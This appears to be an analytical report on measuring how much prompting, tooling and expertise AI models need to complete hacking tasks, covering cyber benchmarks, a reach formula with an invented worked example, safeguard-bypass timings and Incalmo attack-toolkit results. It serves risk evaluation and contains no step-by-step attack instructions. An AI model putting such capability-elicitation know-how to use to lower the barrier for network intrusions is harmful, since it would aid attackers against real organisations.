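# Elicitation effort as a measure of AI model uplift: how much prompting and tooling a model needs, and what that says about misuse

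## What elicitation effort is and why it is read as a sign of wider access

Elicitation effort is what a person must supply to get an AI model to complete a given task, such as prompting skill, detailed instructions, supporting software, repeated attempts and money. Companies and government institutes test new models for abilities that could do harm, especially hacking, and their early tests mostly measured what the best user could get out of a model. Suppose two models can both break into the same test network, but the first needs a security expert to spend a week building software around it and writing out the steps, while the second needs only a one-sentence prompt. A test of the best attainable result would give them the same score. The difference matters for misuse because far more people can type a sentence than can do a week of expert work.

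Evaluators therefore treat a fall in elicitation effort from one model to the next as a sign that a dangerous ability has come within reach of less skilled people. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, drew that conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), after publicly available models solved a set of hacking exercises from plain prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of the field. The inference is plausible, but some of its steps need evidence, while others follow from little more than the meaning of the words.

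### The basic terms

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. A model that gets a sum wrong when a user demands an instant answer may get it right when told to work step by step, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Evaluators once used the word mainly for trying to find a model's upper limit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines it more broadly in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under that definition, evaluators bring out an ability to whatever level their measurement requires, which need not be the upper limit, so a test that deliberately gives a model little help can also count.

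A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. A language model on its own only returns text, but a scaffold lets it send a command to a computer, read the result and send another, for hours if necessary. Claude Code, which Sperisen and colleagues used, is a ready-made scaffold that anyone can install.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with only the other resources available, so measured uplift depends on what the comparison group can use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. If the comparison group had also lacked the internet, the measured uplift would have included whatever a search engine provides.

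A novice is a person without training in the task's field, though studies draw the line in different places. The novices in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, are "script kiddies", meaning low-skill, opportunistic attackers. A biologist who has never attacked a computer counts as a novice in a hacking study but an expert in a laboratory study, so the word means little unless the study reports what its participants knew.

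A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can try attacks safely. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes one in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has nine "flags", short snippets of text placed at successive points in a network built to resemble a real target, and an attacker reaches each by a sequence of actions. Ranges are harder than isolated puzzles because the attacker has to work out what to do next as well as how to do it.

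A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that finding one can take specialists months. An N-day is a flaw that is already public but not patched everywhere. For example, a manufacturer may publish a fix for an office router in March, and many offices may still run the old software in June. Part of the knowledge needed to exploit an N-day is therefore already public, but unskilled attackers used to depend on a better programmer to write the attack code. Sperisen and colleagues argue that an AI agent can now write it on demand.

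### Why evaluators began with the ceiling

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the way to bring it out. A government that mistakes the second case for the first may let a dangerous model through. That risk explains why the UK's AI Security Institute put its early effort into the best-elicited score, the success rate a model reaches when skilled evaluators do all they can. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls avoiding underestimation "a key priority". The institute's methods include prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of many candidate answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another's work.

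An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score will make the opposite error and overestimate the model. The usual remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and score on another. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70 to 80% of items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the reported result, with a handful more for initial exploration.

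Evaluators who want to measure a model's maximum ability also have to decide how to treat failures that remain after tuning. A bug in the scaffold, a badly formatted answer or a refusal is poor evidence about ability, so they may fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Faulty reasoning about a hard technical point still counts as a failure if serious attempts to fix it have not worked. These rules make sense for estimating maximum ability, but the results can't be used to measure effort unless someone records each repair, because each one is help that an ordinary user would have had to supply.

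The AI Security Institute compares the gains from elicitation to an increase in training compute, the computation spent on building the model, of "between five and twenty times". It attributes the comparison only to "research", but the numbers match those of Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which is very probably the source. They measure a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. One scaffold lifted GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, with only basic prompting for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times the training compute, so they put the gain above 10. The scaffold also used about 80 times as much computing per problem.

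Davidson and colleagues reported that most gains across all the techniques exceeded 5 and some exceeded 20. The institute's wording presents these two thresholds as the ends of a range. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates entirely on other people's published results, on models no later than GPT-4, and had little confidence in any single estimate. A few were absurd, such as a gain of 1.2 million for one mathematics model. The comparison is a fair indication that cheap techniques added a great deal in 2023, but it is best not used as a conversion rate for present models.

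Later measurements are more direct, though they are also dated. In the AI Security Institute's tests of models released up to October 2025, two weeks of concentrated work on a scaffold raised one leading model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that an unoptimised scaffold needed. On a public software-engineering benchmark, the advantage of the best outside scaffolds over a minimal one peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then narrowed. The institute could not tell whether models now needed scaffolds less or the benchmark had become too easy. If models needed scaffolds less, people with plain software were getting closer to the results an expert toolmaker could get, and a measure of elicitation effort should detect that change.

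The AI Security Institute had always been interested in more than a model's maximum capability. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) advised that when the feared attacker is inexperienced, tests should use prompts that an inexperienced person would write, perhaps copied from recorded conversations. The later protocol adds that attackers differ in technical ability, knowledge of the field and the computing they can afford.

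### From less help to wider access

That advice assumes that the effort and resources required keep most people from doing serious damage. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that the primary cyber risk from advanced AI is that it makes far easier and cheaper the stages of an attack that have been slow, expensive or impossible for less sophisticated attackers. They count time, labour, specialised knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack at scale among the obstacles. The reasoning from lower effort to greater danger has five steps.

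1. A seriously harmful task needs knowledge and organisation.
2. What the model does not supply, the user must.
3. Fewer people can supply more.
4. So more people can use a model that needs less from them.
5. Some of those people intend harm.

Failed weapons programmes provide good evidence that harmful tasks in biology need knowledge and organisation. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose weapons programme failed even though its lead scientist was a trained virologist and had the relevant written procedures. Sandbrink also notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. In hacking, the knowledge and organisation required vary much more from task to task, so evaluators have to measure them.

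The claim that the user must supply what the model does not is close to a definition, but the user can get what is missing from other people. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, recalls that script kiddies never understood the tools they used, which other people had written, and that the number of potential attackers grew once those tools spread. A published scaffold works the same way. If an expert builds it once and gives it away, the test may have taken a lot of effort, but the next user needs almost none. Other things the user needs may be beyond any chatbot, such as Sandbrink's example of muscle memory at the laboratory bench.

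We can infer that fewer people can supply more elicitation effort only if everyone who can meet the heavier requirement can also meet the lighter one. This condition necessarily holds when comparing step-by-step guidance with a bare goal, because anyone able to guide a model through an attack can also type the goal. It need not hold when one model requires money and another requires skill. If one model needs no expertise but costs $10,000 a run, and another is cheap but needs an expert, different sets of people can use them, and we would have to count to know which set is larger. Even when the condition holds, we can infer only that more people can supply the smaller amount of effort, and we need evidence to establish how many more.

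The step to more users follows from the two before it only if those users can access the model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a strong hacking model under restricted access, could need very little prompting or tooling and still not give the public wider access to its capabilities.

Finally, the evidence on intent differs by field. Sandbrink thinks very few people have the motive for biological terrorism, so a large increase in the number who are able might add almost nobody who is also willing. Many more people are willing to commit cybercrime; Rodriguez and colleagues start from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Schneier argues that murderous doctors are rare because the long training that gives doctors their skill also gives them a moral code, which people who get the ability without the training lack. If he is right, the average newcomer is more dangerous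 than the average expert who could already do the task. He gives no figures, however, and selection might explain the same pattern, since someone who wants to do harm quickly is unlikely to spend ten years in medical school.

Even if we grant all five premises, they show only that more people would be able and willing to attack, not that damage would increase. Defenders use the same models, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that a test of attack alone does not measure defenders' gains.

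### Best score, minimum help and safeguards

A new model may alarm evaluators because its best-elicited score has gone up, its minimum help has gone down, or its safeguards are weaker. Minimum help is the least assistance with which the model succeeds at a chosen rate. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop people from using a model for harm. Reports of "more dangerous" models often don't distinguish between these three changes.

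A car shows how they can change separately. A stronger engine improves a racing driver's best lap but leaves a learner no better off, and possibly worse. An automatic gearbox helps the racing driver little, but it reduces the number of lessons the learner needs before she can drive across town. A breath-alcohol lock on the ignition keeps certain people from starting the engine, without affecting lap times or the number of lessons needed. If a mechanic removes the lock, the car is as fast and as easy to drive as before.

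Let *s(h)* be the share of attempts on which a model succeeds when the user supplies help level *h*, on a scale from the bare goal to live expert guidance. The best-elicited score is the highest success rate that skilled evaluators can obtain by any means. Minimum help is the smallest *h* for which *s(h)* reaches a chosen rate *r*. Suppose a hypothetical old model succeeds on 5% of attempts from the bare goal and 60% with expert guidance. A new model succeeds on 55% and 60%, and neither model can be pushed above 60%. If *r* is 50%, the two models have the same best-elicited score, but minimum help has fallen to the bare goal for the new model.

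Economists of AI development use a similar pair of ideas. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an access effect, where a given level of performance requires less data, from a performance effect, where a given amount of data yields better performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies the distinction to the money developers spend on training. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017, for example, cost $5 in 2021. The parallel with elicitation is loose, since these papers are about developers training models rather than users prompting them, but one observation seems to carry over. The same improvement commonly produces both effects at once, so the best-equipped get new abilities first and everyone else gets the old ones with fewer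 resources.

Sometimes, though, the help a model needs falls with little change in its ceiling. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes further training that made GPT-3 much better at doing what users asked. The training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original run, and OpenAI said it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. Scores on academic tests stayed roughly the same, yet people preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. OpenAI also warned that models that follow instructions better may be easier to misuse.

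A model's best score can also rise without the model offering anything new to a person who stops at a small budget. The AI Security Institute found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens, and its comparisons suggested that models differ in how well they use a long run. A model could therefore achieve a higher best score just by making better use of the larger budget.

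The strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into them. Across the systems in one public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found almost no relation between general ability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for another system released six months later.

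Those hours are effort too, and measurements go wrong here. If testers leave the safeguards on, a model that refuses often will appear to need a lot of help, although it might do the task at once for anyone who got past the refusals. Testing with the safeguards off shows how much help the model needs with the task itself, but not what a member of the public would face. Either test is legitimate if the evaluator reports which one it was, but many have not. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in July 2025, it found that only Anthropic and OpenAI reported tests on versions of their models without safety training. The two also gave their models different numbers of tries at a hacking exercise, with Anthropic reporting success within 30 attempts and OpenAI within 12.

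## Setting up the test: whose effort counts and how to grade the help

The number of tries is not the only test setting that can spoil a comparison between models. Changing the imagined user, the definition of success, what that user could have done without the model, or which kinds of help are recorded can also make a model look easy or hard to use. None of these choices has a single right answer, but the evaluator has to make them before the first run and keep them the same for every model. Otherwise, a fall in minimum help may come from a change in the test rather than in the model.

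### The actor

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reviews the risk policies of the forum's members, all large AI developers. Those policies mostly focus on attackers with little skill. They generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the forum thinks such groups may be able to do the most harm. Amazon's policy focuses on a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

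One reason to test with novices in mind is that they far outnumber experts. Another is that a novice can give a model so little help that any drop in the help it needs matters. The drawback is that a novice who gets through one step of an attack may get stuck at the next.

A criminal group has staff and some money, so any one member's skill at writing prompts matters less. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that financially motivated attackers adopt a technology when it substantially cuts the cost of what they already do or lets them target many victims at once. An evaluator should therefore record the cost of each success for this actor and the hours of skilled work it required.

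A state hacking team can already supply every kind of help on the scale, including a live expert. A drop in the minimum help a model needs saves the team some labour, but what new things the team can do depends on the model's score with the best elicitation.

One set of runs can serve for all of these actors if it covers every help level. The evaluator then reads the results at the level that matches the chosen actor. Runs at the lowest level need a novice's own wording, because a security engineer who writes the "novice" prompt will tend to include the right technical word without noticing.

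### The task and its success check

Narrow tasks are easy to run in large numbers, and a program can grade them. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for the leading developers, argues for longer scenarios that chain many steps together, as real operations do. Long scenarios also give the user more places to get stuck, which a measure of effort should capture. But they take a lot of work to build, so there are few of them. Six senior security experts worked on *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which includes eight cyber ranges modelled on company networks, with 156 machines, and 15 real web applications with 110 flaws.

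Four older benchmarks, all made of narrower tasks, show how much the success check matters. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 puzzles from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which the solver has to extract a hidden string, so the marking program only has to compare two strings. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, and the model has to write an input that crashes the program. A run succeeds if the input crashes the version before the fix but not the version after it, which ties the crash to the intended flaw. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar before-and-after check to 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 critical flaws in web applications and accepts any of eight outcomes,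 such as taking the site offline or reading a protected part of its database.

A check tied to one particular flaw guards against false credit, but it also fails a model that finds a different flaw, even if that flaw would serve an attacker just as well. In the CyberGym experiments, 759 of the models' inputs also crashed the repaired version, and the benchmark counts them all as failures. When Wang and colleagues followed them up, they found nine previously unreported flaws.

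Checking outcomes, as CVE-Bench does, measures something closer to what an attacker wants, but it is easier to fool. The benchmark's first version gave credit for some attacks that may never have taken effect. *CyberEvolver* (2026) cites an audit that estimated one such fault could raise a score over five attempts from 12.5% to about 57.5%. An outcome check still seems the better choice for assessing misuse, provided someone has first tried to cheat it.

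### The baseline

In its policy, Amazon asks about uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether its model adds to what is already available, and it requires the evaluator to test what the tools do by themselves. In CVE-Bench, one team of agents (models that act through tools) owed much of its success to a free program that tests databases automatically. Attacks on databases made up 68% of that team's successes when it had no description of the flaw. A novice can run the same program without any model. Zhu and colleagues compared several agents with one another, but we would also want a run of the program alone before crediting the model with those successes.

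Comparing a new model with its predecessor isolates what the new one adds. But this baseline moves with each release, so a large gain spread over five releases could look like a small step each time. An evaluator who uses it should also keep one fixed reference point.

A third candidate for the baseline is the best model that anyone can download. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the AI Security Institute found that the downloadable GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest models released four months before it. In the institute's 2025 tests, downloadable models had trailed the strongest models by six to ten months. A model's uplift over "what was available without it" may therefore last only a few months, so the baseline needs a date.

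A model's help can also be measured against human working times. Zhang, Perry and colleagues record how long the fastest team took to solve each puzzle, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. These figures estimate how much labour a model replaces, but not what a novice could do without it, which for many of these tasks is probably close to nothing however long he works.

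### The kinds of effort

A detailed prompt doesn't prove that the user has domain knowledge, since he may have pasted it in without understanding it. He does need that knowledge to write such a prompt himself, or to notice when the model's report of success is wrong. Some help requires neither detailed instructions nor domain knowledge. In the CyberGym tests, OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped for user confirmation, which ended the run because no user was there. It solved about 2.5% of the tasks. Anyone could have typed "carry on", so a help scale that starts with a single message and no replies may overstate how much help this sort of model needs. Nobody measured how much the reply would have raised its score.

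Expert knowledge can also enter through the tools. Liu and colleagues gave every agent a machine with a standard set of attack software, further tools chosen from their own experience of testing networks, and short notes on using them. Even at the lowest help level, where the agent receives only the target's address, it works on a computer that experts have prepared. This is fair for comparing models with each other, but a novice with an ordinary laptop would start without that preparation.

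The effect of a scaffold depends on the model. Zhang, Perry and colleagues tried four scaffolds with three attempts per task. The one that gave the model fuller control of the command line raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds and got similar scores, but each scaffold solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the scaffold in a benchmark is one configuration among many that an attacker might use. Whether a scaffold counts as the user's effort depends on whether someone else has already built and shared it.

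A user can keep retrying if failures have no consequences. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold found 16.1% of the web flaws in an average run and 28.2% in at least one of three runs. If each run had an independent 16.1% chance of finding each flaw, three runs would have found about 41%. The shortfall means that failures cluster on the same hard flaws, so a user can't find them all by retrying.

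Money buys more attempts and longer reasoning. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when Wang and colleagues switched its reasoning from minimal to high. Changing that setting takes no skill, but it raises the bill. Many tasks have nevertheless become cheap to run. On 5 November 2026, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and repairing security bugs, listed the leading model, Wonder, at 80.36% for $3.66 a test and GPT-6 Sol at 77.98% for $1.34. Such prices usually exclude labour. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, counts all tools as free, which is reasonable for comparing models but leaves out the work of setting the tools up.

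Ideally, evaluators would record all six kinds of effort (instructions, knowledge, scaffold, tools, attempts, money) for every run and change only one at a time. Few can test every combination. Most published designs vary information and hold the rest fixed.

### How existing benchmarks grade help

| Benchmark | Least help | In between | Most help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Goal and starting files | None | A series of questions that lead towards the answer |
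| CyberGym | Source code (Level 0) | Written description of the flaw (Level 1); record of where the program crashed (Level 2) | The fix itself (Level 3) |
| BountyBench | The system alone | Category of weakness; category and title of the bug report | Full bug report |
| CVE-Bench | Address and eight possible goals ("zero-day") | None | Published description of the flaw ("one-day", a kind of N-day) |
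| AgentCyberRange, web tasks | Address | Which pages have flaws | Type of flaw on each page |

The extra information made a large difference in CyberGym, BountyBench and AgentCyberRange. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of CyberGym's flaws from the source code alone (Level 0) and about 9.4% (141 of 1,507) with the written description, and it did better still at Levels 2 and 3. Part of the gap between the first two scores comes from the success check, because a model at Level 0 may look for any flaw but gets credit only for the intended one.

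All eight agents in BountyBench did better with more information, with up to three attempts per task. Without information, they found between 0% and 12.5% of the flaws. With the full report, they exploited between 32.5% and 67.5%, although in that setting they also received the program that would check their attack. OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model did best without information but came fourth with the report. The counts without information are small (12.5% is five flaws), but the change in ranking suggests that a model's performance with a lot of help may not predict its performance with little.

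BountyBench also shows how a user could substitute repeated attempts for knowledge. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues told the agents the category of weakness, the total reward value of the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such categories, so a user who doesn't know which one applies could have the model try them one after another.

Newer models still gain from hints. The most informative hints raised GPT-5.5's score on Liu and colleagues' web tasks from 16.1% to 33.0%. On the tasks inside company networks, where the hints included a map and the known weaknesses, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Much of the difficulty was finding where the flaws were. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling the agents which pages had flaws raised one agent's score by almost 22 percentage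 points.

Cybench and CVE-Bench gave weaker results. Cybench's guiding questions break a puzzle into steps. When models had one attempt per puzzle, the questions raised the scores of four models, lowered three and left one unchanged. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%. One puzzle is worth 2.5 points, so most of these changes amount to one or two puzzles. Knowing the next step doesn't help much if the model can't carry it out. On the hardest puzzle, the questions pointed to the right cryptographic technique, but no model succeeded.

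Without a description of the flaw, the best agents in CVE-Bench solved 8% of tasks with one attempt and 10% with five. With the description, the rates were 7% and 12.5%. One agent, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the description, because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. The scale therefore has to allow for the fact that more help can make a result worse.

Researchers differ on which CyberGym level is most realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) chooses Level 1 because Levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Level 1 fits a developer who has just received a bug report. Wang and colleagues defend Level 3 as the situation of an attacker who studies a published fix while many users still run the old version, and for N-days they seem to be right. Anyone can download the fix to an open-source program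 for free, whereas the crash record at Level 2 may never have left the maintainer's computer. More people may therefore be able to supply the help at Level 3, even though it reveals more of the solution, and reach depends on how many people can supply the help.

Scores with little help are now much higher. On Cybench, no model in 2024 got past 27.5%, even with guidance and three attempts. Claude Mythos Preview now solves 100% without guidance, according to *CyBench*, a score-tracking page from LLM Stats. *CyberEvolver* lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 90% on CVE-Bench in February 2026, when the model was given neither source code nor a description of the flaw. That run used 34 of the 40 tasks and the first version of the benchmark, so the 90% is not directly comparable with the earlier 8%. Even so, these models do more with little help than the older ones did with the most help either benchmark offered.

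CyberGym should give a finer picture because it has four levels, but depthfirst, a security company, complains in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that developers mostly publish Level 1 scores. The best Level 1 score rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and several companies now report more than 90%. depthfirst adds that some of the remaining failures come from faults in the benchmark, so a difference between 90% and 95% may mean little. The missing Level 0 scores would be more useful for measuring effort than another few points at Level 1.

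A more demanding successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), requires the agent to find a flaw, prove it and repair it, and compares this with a setting where the agent is given the proof. Agents were good at repairing flaws but still had trouble finding and proving them.

### Solve rate, minimum help and reach

The solve rate *p(m,t,h)* is the earlier success rate *s(h)* at help level *h*, with the model *m* and the task *t* written out. The chosen threshold is again *r*. *N(h)* is the number of people in the stated population who can supply at least level *h*.

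- Minimum help, *H(m,t)*, is the lowest *h* for which *p(m,t,h)* ≥ *r*.
- Reach, *R(m,t)*, is *N(H(m,t))*, the number of people who can supply the minimum help.
- Expected successes, *E(m,t)*, is the sum over all people of *p(m,t,h)*, where *h* is the highest level that each person can supply.

To calculate *E(m,t)*, let *n(h)* be the number of people whose highest level is exactly *h*. This is *N(h)* minus the number who can supply the next level up. Then *E(m,t)* is the sum of *n(h)* × *p(m,t,h)* over all levels.

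The formula for expected successes assumes that everyone makes one attempt and gives the model as much help as they can. If more help sometimes hurts, as it did for AutoGPT, the formula should instead use each person's highest success rate across the levels of help they can give, assuming they would find out which level works best.

A benchmark score is not quite the *p* in these formulas, because it averages over tasks. A model that scores 50% may solve every task half the time, or solve half the tasks every time and the others never. A patient user can solve almost any task with the first kind of model by retrying, but retrying doesn't help with the tasks the second kind never solves. Evaluators can only distinguish the two by running the same task repeatedly.

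### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two models attempt one task at five levels of help, L0 to L4, and 900 people might try the task.

| Help level | Model A | Model B | People who can supply at least this | People whose highest level this is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: goal only | 0% | 35% | 900 | 500 |
| L1: target details | 5% | 50% | 400 | 340 |
| L2: step-by-step plan | 20% | 70% | 60 | 50 |
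| L3: expert scaffold | 60% | 85% | 10 | 8 |
| L4: live expert | 80% | 90% | 2 | 2 |

The best-elicited score rises only from 80% to 90%, but at a threshold of 50%, reach grows from 10 people to 400. Model A first meets the threshold at L3, with an expert scaffold that ten people can supply, while Model B meets it at L1, with details of the target that 400 people can supply.

With a threshold of 30%, model A still needs L3 but model B needs only the goal, so reach rises from 10 for model A to 900 for model B. At 20%, model A needs only a step-by-step plan, and reach rises from 60 to 900. The same two models differ in reach by a factor of 40, 90 or 15, depending on the threshold the evaluator picked.

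The problem is worse when a model's solve rate is close to the threshold. Model B scores exactly 50% at L1. Raising the threshold to 51% would move its minimum help to L2 and cut its reach from 400 to 60. If the evaluator had estimated the rate from 20 runs, nine successes instead of ten would have had the same effect. Anyone who reports reach should therefore also publish the solve rate at every level and the number of runs used to estimate each rate.

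The success threshold should depend on the consequences of failure for the attacker. Someone who can retry unnoticed doesn't need a high success rate. If attempts are independent, 14 tries at 5% give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, so even model A would serve a patient user who has only the target details. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, a 50% success rate may be too low to call the model useful. An evaluator ought to set the threshold for the chosen actor and task before seeing the results.

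Calculating expected successes doesn't require a threshold. Model A's expected total is 500 × 0 + 340 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.80 = 33.4. Model B's is 175 + 170 + 35 + 6.8 + 1.8 = 388.6, almost twelve times as many.

This total treats all successes as equal. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to compare uplift spread over many novices with uplift that lets a single actor carry out a large attack. In the example, the 840 people at the two lowest levels account for 345 of model B's expected successes, and the two people with live expertise account for 1.8. For the two groups to do equal harm, a success by one of the two experts would have to do nearly 200 times as much damage as a success by one of the 840. It could if the experts work for a state and the others want small sums of money, so an evaluator who cares about total harm has to weight each actor's successes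 by the damage they would do.

### Why the population figures are the hardest to know

Unlike a solve rate, the number of people who could supply a step-by-step plan and would use it to break into a network can't be checked by rerunning a test. People who mean to commit crimes don't fill in surveys about their skills, and figures for the security profession count the wrong people. Skill also varies by target, so the same person may be at L3 for web applications and at L0 for industrial equipment.

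These figures also affect the result most where they are least reliable. Suppose the true number of people who can at least state the goal is 9,000, not 900, with the other counts unchanged. Model A's expected successes stay at 33.4, because it never succeeds when given only the goal. Model B's rise from 388.6 to 3,223.6, and the ratio between the models goes from about 12 to about 97. A guess at the number of would-be attackers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is rare for solve rates.

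Someone who can get a model's help with one task may still be unable to commit the crime. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models seemed well suited to writing such messages cheaply and in bulk, and using them for this took little skill. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. An industry group saw attacks drop suddenly after March of that year, and attributed this to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the messages was probably not what had limited attackers, though they allow that adoption may have been slow. If they are right, counting everyone able to prompt a model for a phishing message would have greatly overstated the number of new attackers.

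Some conclusions don't require knowing how many people are at each level. In the example, model B beats model A at every level, so its expected successes are higher whatever the population looks like, and the counts affect only the size of the increase. If model B did better when given only the goal but worse with an expert scaffold, which model was more dangerous would also depend on the counts.

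## Cyber tests in which newer models needed less help

An evaluator can test whether a newer model needs less help by removing something an older model needed and checking whether the newer one still succeeds. More often, evaluators give every model the same short instructions and compare the scores. Removing help is more informative because the older model is already known to be able to do the task with enough help. If the older model fails with the same short instructions, it may have needed a hint or been unable to do the task at all. Evaluators can only distinguish these cases by running the older model again with more help, and reports on this year's strongest models mostly omit such runs.

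### Taking the toolkit away

In the clearest case of help being removed, models first used Incalmo, a toolkit that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built in 2025. An attack on a company network takes many steps, and a model with an ordinary command line has to get the exact commands right at each one. A model using Incalmo only has to choose the next task, such as looking for other machines or moving to one of them, and prewritten code in the toolkit turns that choice into commands. Incalmo is a scaffold with expert knowledge built in, so it belongs near L3 in the invented example.

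Anthropic reported tests of six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One network recreated the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax, and another recreated the attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Without the Incalmo toolkit, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best result was a single file stolen by Claude Sonnet 3.5. With it, models took over five networks completely and four in part. The prompts only introduced the toolkit, the scenario and the goal, and nobody guided the models after that.

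The networks had no active defences, and every attack relied on publicly known flaws. The researchers had also built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. Someone attacking a real network would have to write more tools, which a beginner could not do.

In *Incalmo*, a later version of the paper, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested the toolkit on 40 networks. It succeeded on 37, meaning that the attacker obtained at least one important machine or set of data. The comparable earlier result is therefore the nine of ten that included partial successes, and the two rates are almost the same. A successful attack took 12 to 54 minutes and cost $15 or less.

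Singer and colleagues also tried replacing the toolkit with a prompt, written with a security expert at an AI company, for models using an ordinary command line. The best model with this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. Models carried out only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks correctly. They pursued irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong, and were hindered by their growing records of earlier steps. The expert prompt helped much less than the expert software, although both would rank high on most scales of help.

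Two other comparisons help show where the ability came from. PentestGPT, a program that tells a human operator what to type, made almost no progress on ten of the networks, so a person who only carries out a model's suggestions adds little. Caldera, a free attack tool with a library of over 1,000 actions and no language model, also failed on most of them. The Caldera test is close to the tool-only run that the CVE-Bench comparison lacked, although Caldera's tools differ from Incalmo's. With Incalmo, even the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most networks. Singer and colleagues concluded that how the toolkit divided the work mattered more than the model's size.

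They published all their code, partly so that defenders could test their own networks. Even without a new model, that reduced the effort needed to attack networks that have the kinds of flaws Incalmo covers.

In January 2026 Anthropic tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on these networks without the Incalmo toolkit. The model had a command line and the standard attack tools that come with a free operating system. It succeeded on "a minority of the networks", according to Anthropic's announcement, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*. On the Equifax copy, it succeeded in two of five trials. On five of the nine networks in this round, it made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

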